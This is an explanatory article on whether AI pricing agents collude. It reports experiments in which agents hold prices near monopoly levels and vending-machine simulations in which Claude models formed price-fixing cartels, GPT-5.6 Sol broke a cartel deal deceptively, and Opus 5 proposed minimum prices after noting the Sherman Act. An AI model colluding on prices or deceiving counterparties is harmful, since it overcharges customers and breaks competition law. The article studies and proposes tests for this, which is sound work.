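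Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the two firms earned almost as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. To test this, they rewound a simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war. Prices then rose substantially, which is good evidence that this reasoning helped cause the high prices. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that agents based on GPT-5.2 also set high prices, even with high reasoning effort.

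Competing businesses may use different models, so Lee tested markets with four sellers and a mix of cheap models from four companies. The models used little or no reasoning before setting their prices. Each market ran 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

In the table, 0% for sellers is the profit they would earn under competition, and 100% is the profit a monopoly would earn. For customers, 0% is their gain under a monopoly, and 100% is their gain under competition.

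| Models setting the prices | Sellers' result | Customers' result |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 72% | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 76% |
| Four GPT | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | −1% |
| One of each | 2% | 94% |

Low profits don't always mean low prices. The GPT sellers often charged more than a monopoly would, which lowered their own profits and hurt their customers.

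Mixing different models in a market didn't reliably protect customers either. The market with all four models was nearly competitive, but sellers captured the most profit when Gemini and Claude were mixed. Given how many comparisons Lee made, most of the differences between mixed and single-model markets could be due to chance. Lee also expects the models' ranking to change as companies release new ones.

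The agents in these experiments had instructions to maximise their own profit, and none had a reward that included a competitor's profit. Leaving competitors' profits out of an agent's reward is therefore not enough to keep prices competitive.

Some evidence comes from real markets, though not from language models. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, their margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. Firms that adopt such tools may differ from others in many ways, so the petrol-station comparison is more convincing.

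### Price-fixing among vending machines

Agents that can talk to each other can collude openly. The company Andon Labs tests this with a simulation in which competing agents run vending machines at the same location, each trying to make as much money as possible. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its competitors.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted with other agents much more overall.

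These cartels often don't last. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a test in which all the agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one.

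Customers benefit when a price-fixing agreement breaks down. If Sol had kept its word, its drinks would have stayed at $2.15 or more. A rule that makes agents keep their promises, or a penalty for breaking them, would therefore strengthen a cartel. A developer who adds such a rule also has to stop agents from making promises to competitors about prices.

Telling an agent not to collude may not be enough. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed setting minimum prices or dividing up the products.

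*Institutional AI* tested a ban on collusion more systematically, in a market where two firms chose how much of two products to sell. According to Lee, the ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Lee also describes an earlier study of this kind of market, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which the agents divided the products between them without communicating.

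### Whose gains should count

A developer who wants an agent to consider other people's gains has to specify whose. In the two-shop example, a weight of 0.5 on customers' total gain lowers the price from $60 to $52, while the same weight on the other shop's profit raises the price to $64.

Counting everyone equally doesn't solve the problem. If both agents gave full weight to the customers and to each other, they would charge $40 and neither shop would make a profit.

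Counting the counterparty's gain and ignoring competitors' gains is not enough, because competitors sometimes negotiate with each other, for example over a shared delivery van. The Nash product includes the counterparty's gain whether the counterparty is a customer or a competitor. If the two shops' agents could also discuss prices, an agent trained on the Nash product would favour $70, because each shop would then gain $100 compared with no agreement.

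Advantage Alignment has a similar problem, because the weight it gives the other side depends on how well the agent has done so far. If two shops were competing, it would train one shop's agent to reward the other for keeping prices high and to punish it for offering customers a better price.

The safest approach is probably to limit any welfare weight to sales between a buyer and a seller, and to use software to block messages between competitors about prices. Agents could still collude without messages, which is harder to prohibit because competition law generally requires an agreement. Developers could test a pricing agent against copies of itself and against other models before release. In a simulator, they can calculate the competitive price and check whether the agents' prices stay well above it.

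Deals between a buyer and a seller can also hurt people who aren't competitors or customers. Suppose the buyer and seller of the $100 item agree on delivery at 5 a.m., which saves each of them $5. The noise wakes neighbours who would together have paid $30 to avoid it. The buyer and seller's joint welfare rises by $10, but total welfare, including the neighbours', falls by $20. An agent can't be expected to identify everyone a deal might hurt, so laws on noise, pollution and safety still matter even if both sides' agents are considerate.

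### Data that could settle the question

None of these experiments varied both the number of competing sellers and the strength of each side's agent. An online marketplace could do this by randomly giving people a strong or weak agent and letting each agent see one, three or ten sellers of the same item. If the price difference between strong and weak agents shrank towards zero as the number of sellers rose, competition would be protecting the weaker side. If it stayed the same, people with weak agents would need some other protection.

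The marketplace would have to record each person's price limit before trading, along with every offer and when it arrived, even in failed negotiations. Researchers could then see whether a weak agent paid too much because nobody offered a better price or because it ignored one.

This would take many more deals than Anthropic's market produced. Anthropic estimated the Opus sellers' advantage from 782 deals, with a margin of error of about $2.40. If prices varied as much as they did there, researchers would need roughly 20,000 deals to tell reliably whether more competition had halved that advantage. A large marketplace could easily collect that many.

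Some participants should also see how their price compares with what others paid for the same item. If they then switched to better agents, a simple disclosure rule could help competition protect them. If they didn't switch, or couldn't afford to, they would still get worse terms despite having the information.

To measure collusion, researchers would need sellers' costs and prices before and after they adopted pricing agents, as well as which model each seller used. They would learn most by comparing local markets where one seller had adopted an agent with those where all of them had. If margins rose only in the second group, as they did at the German petrol stations, the likely cause would be the agents' effect on each other. Researchers could then use records of the agents' messages to help determine whether they had agreed on prices or reached them without agreement.
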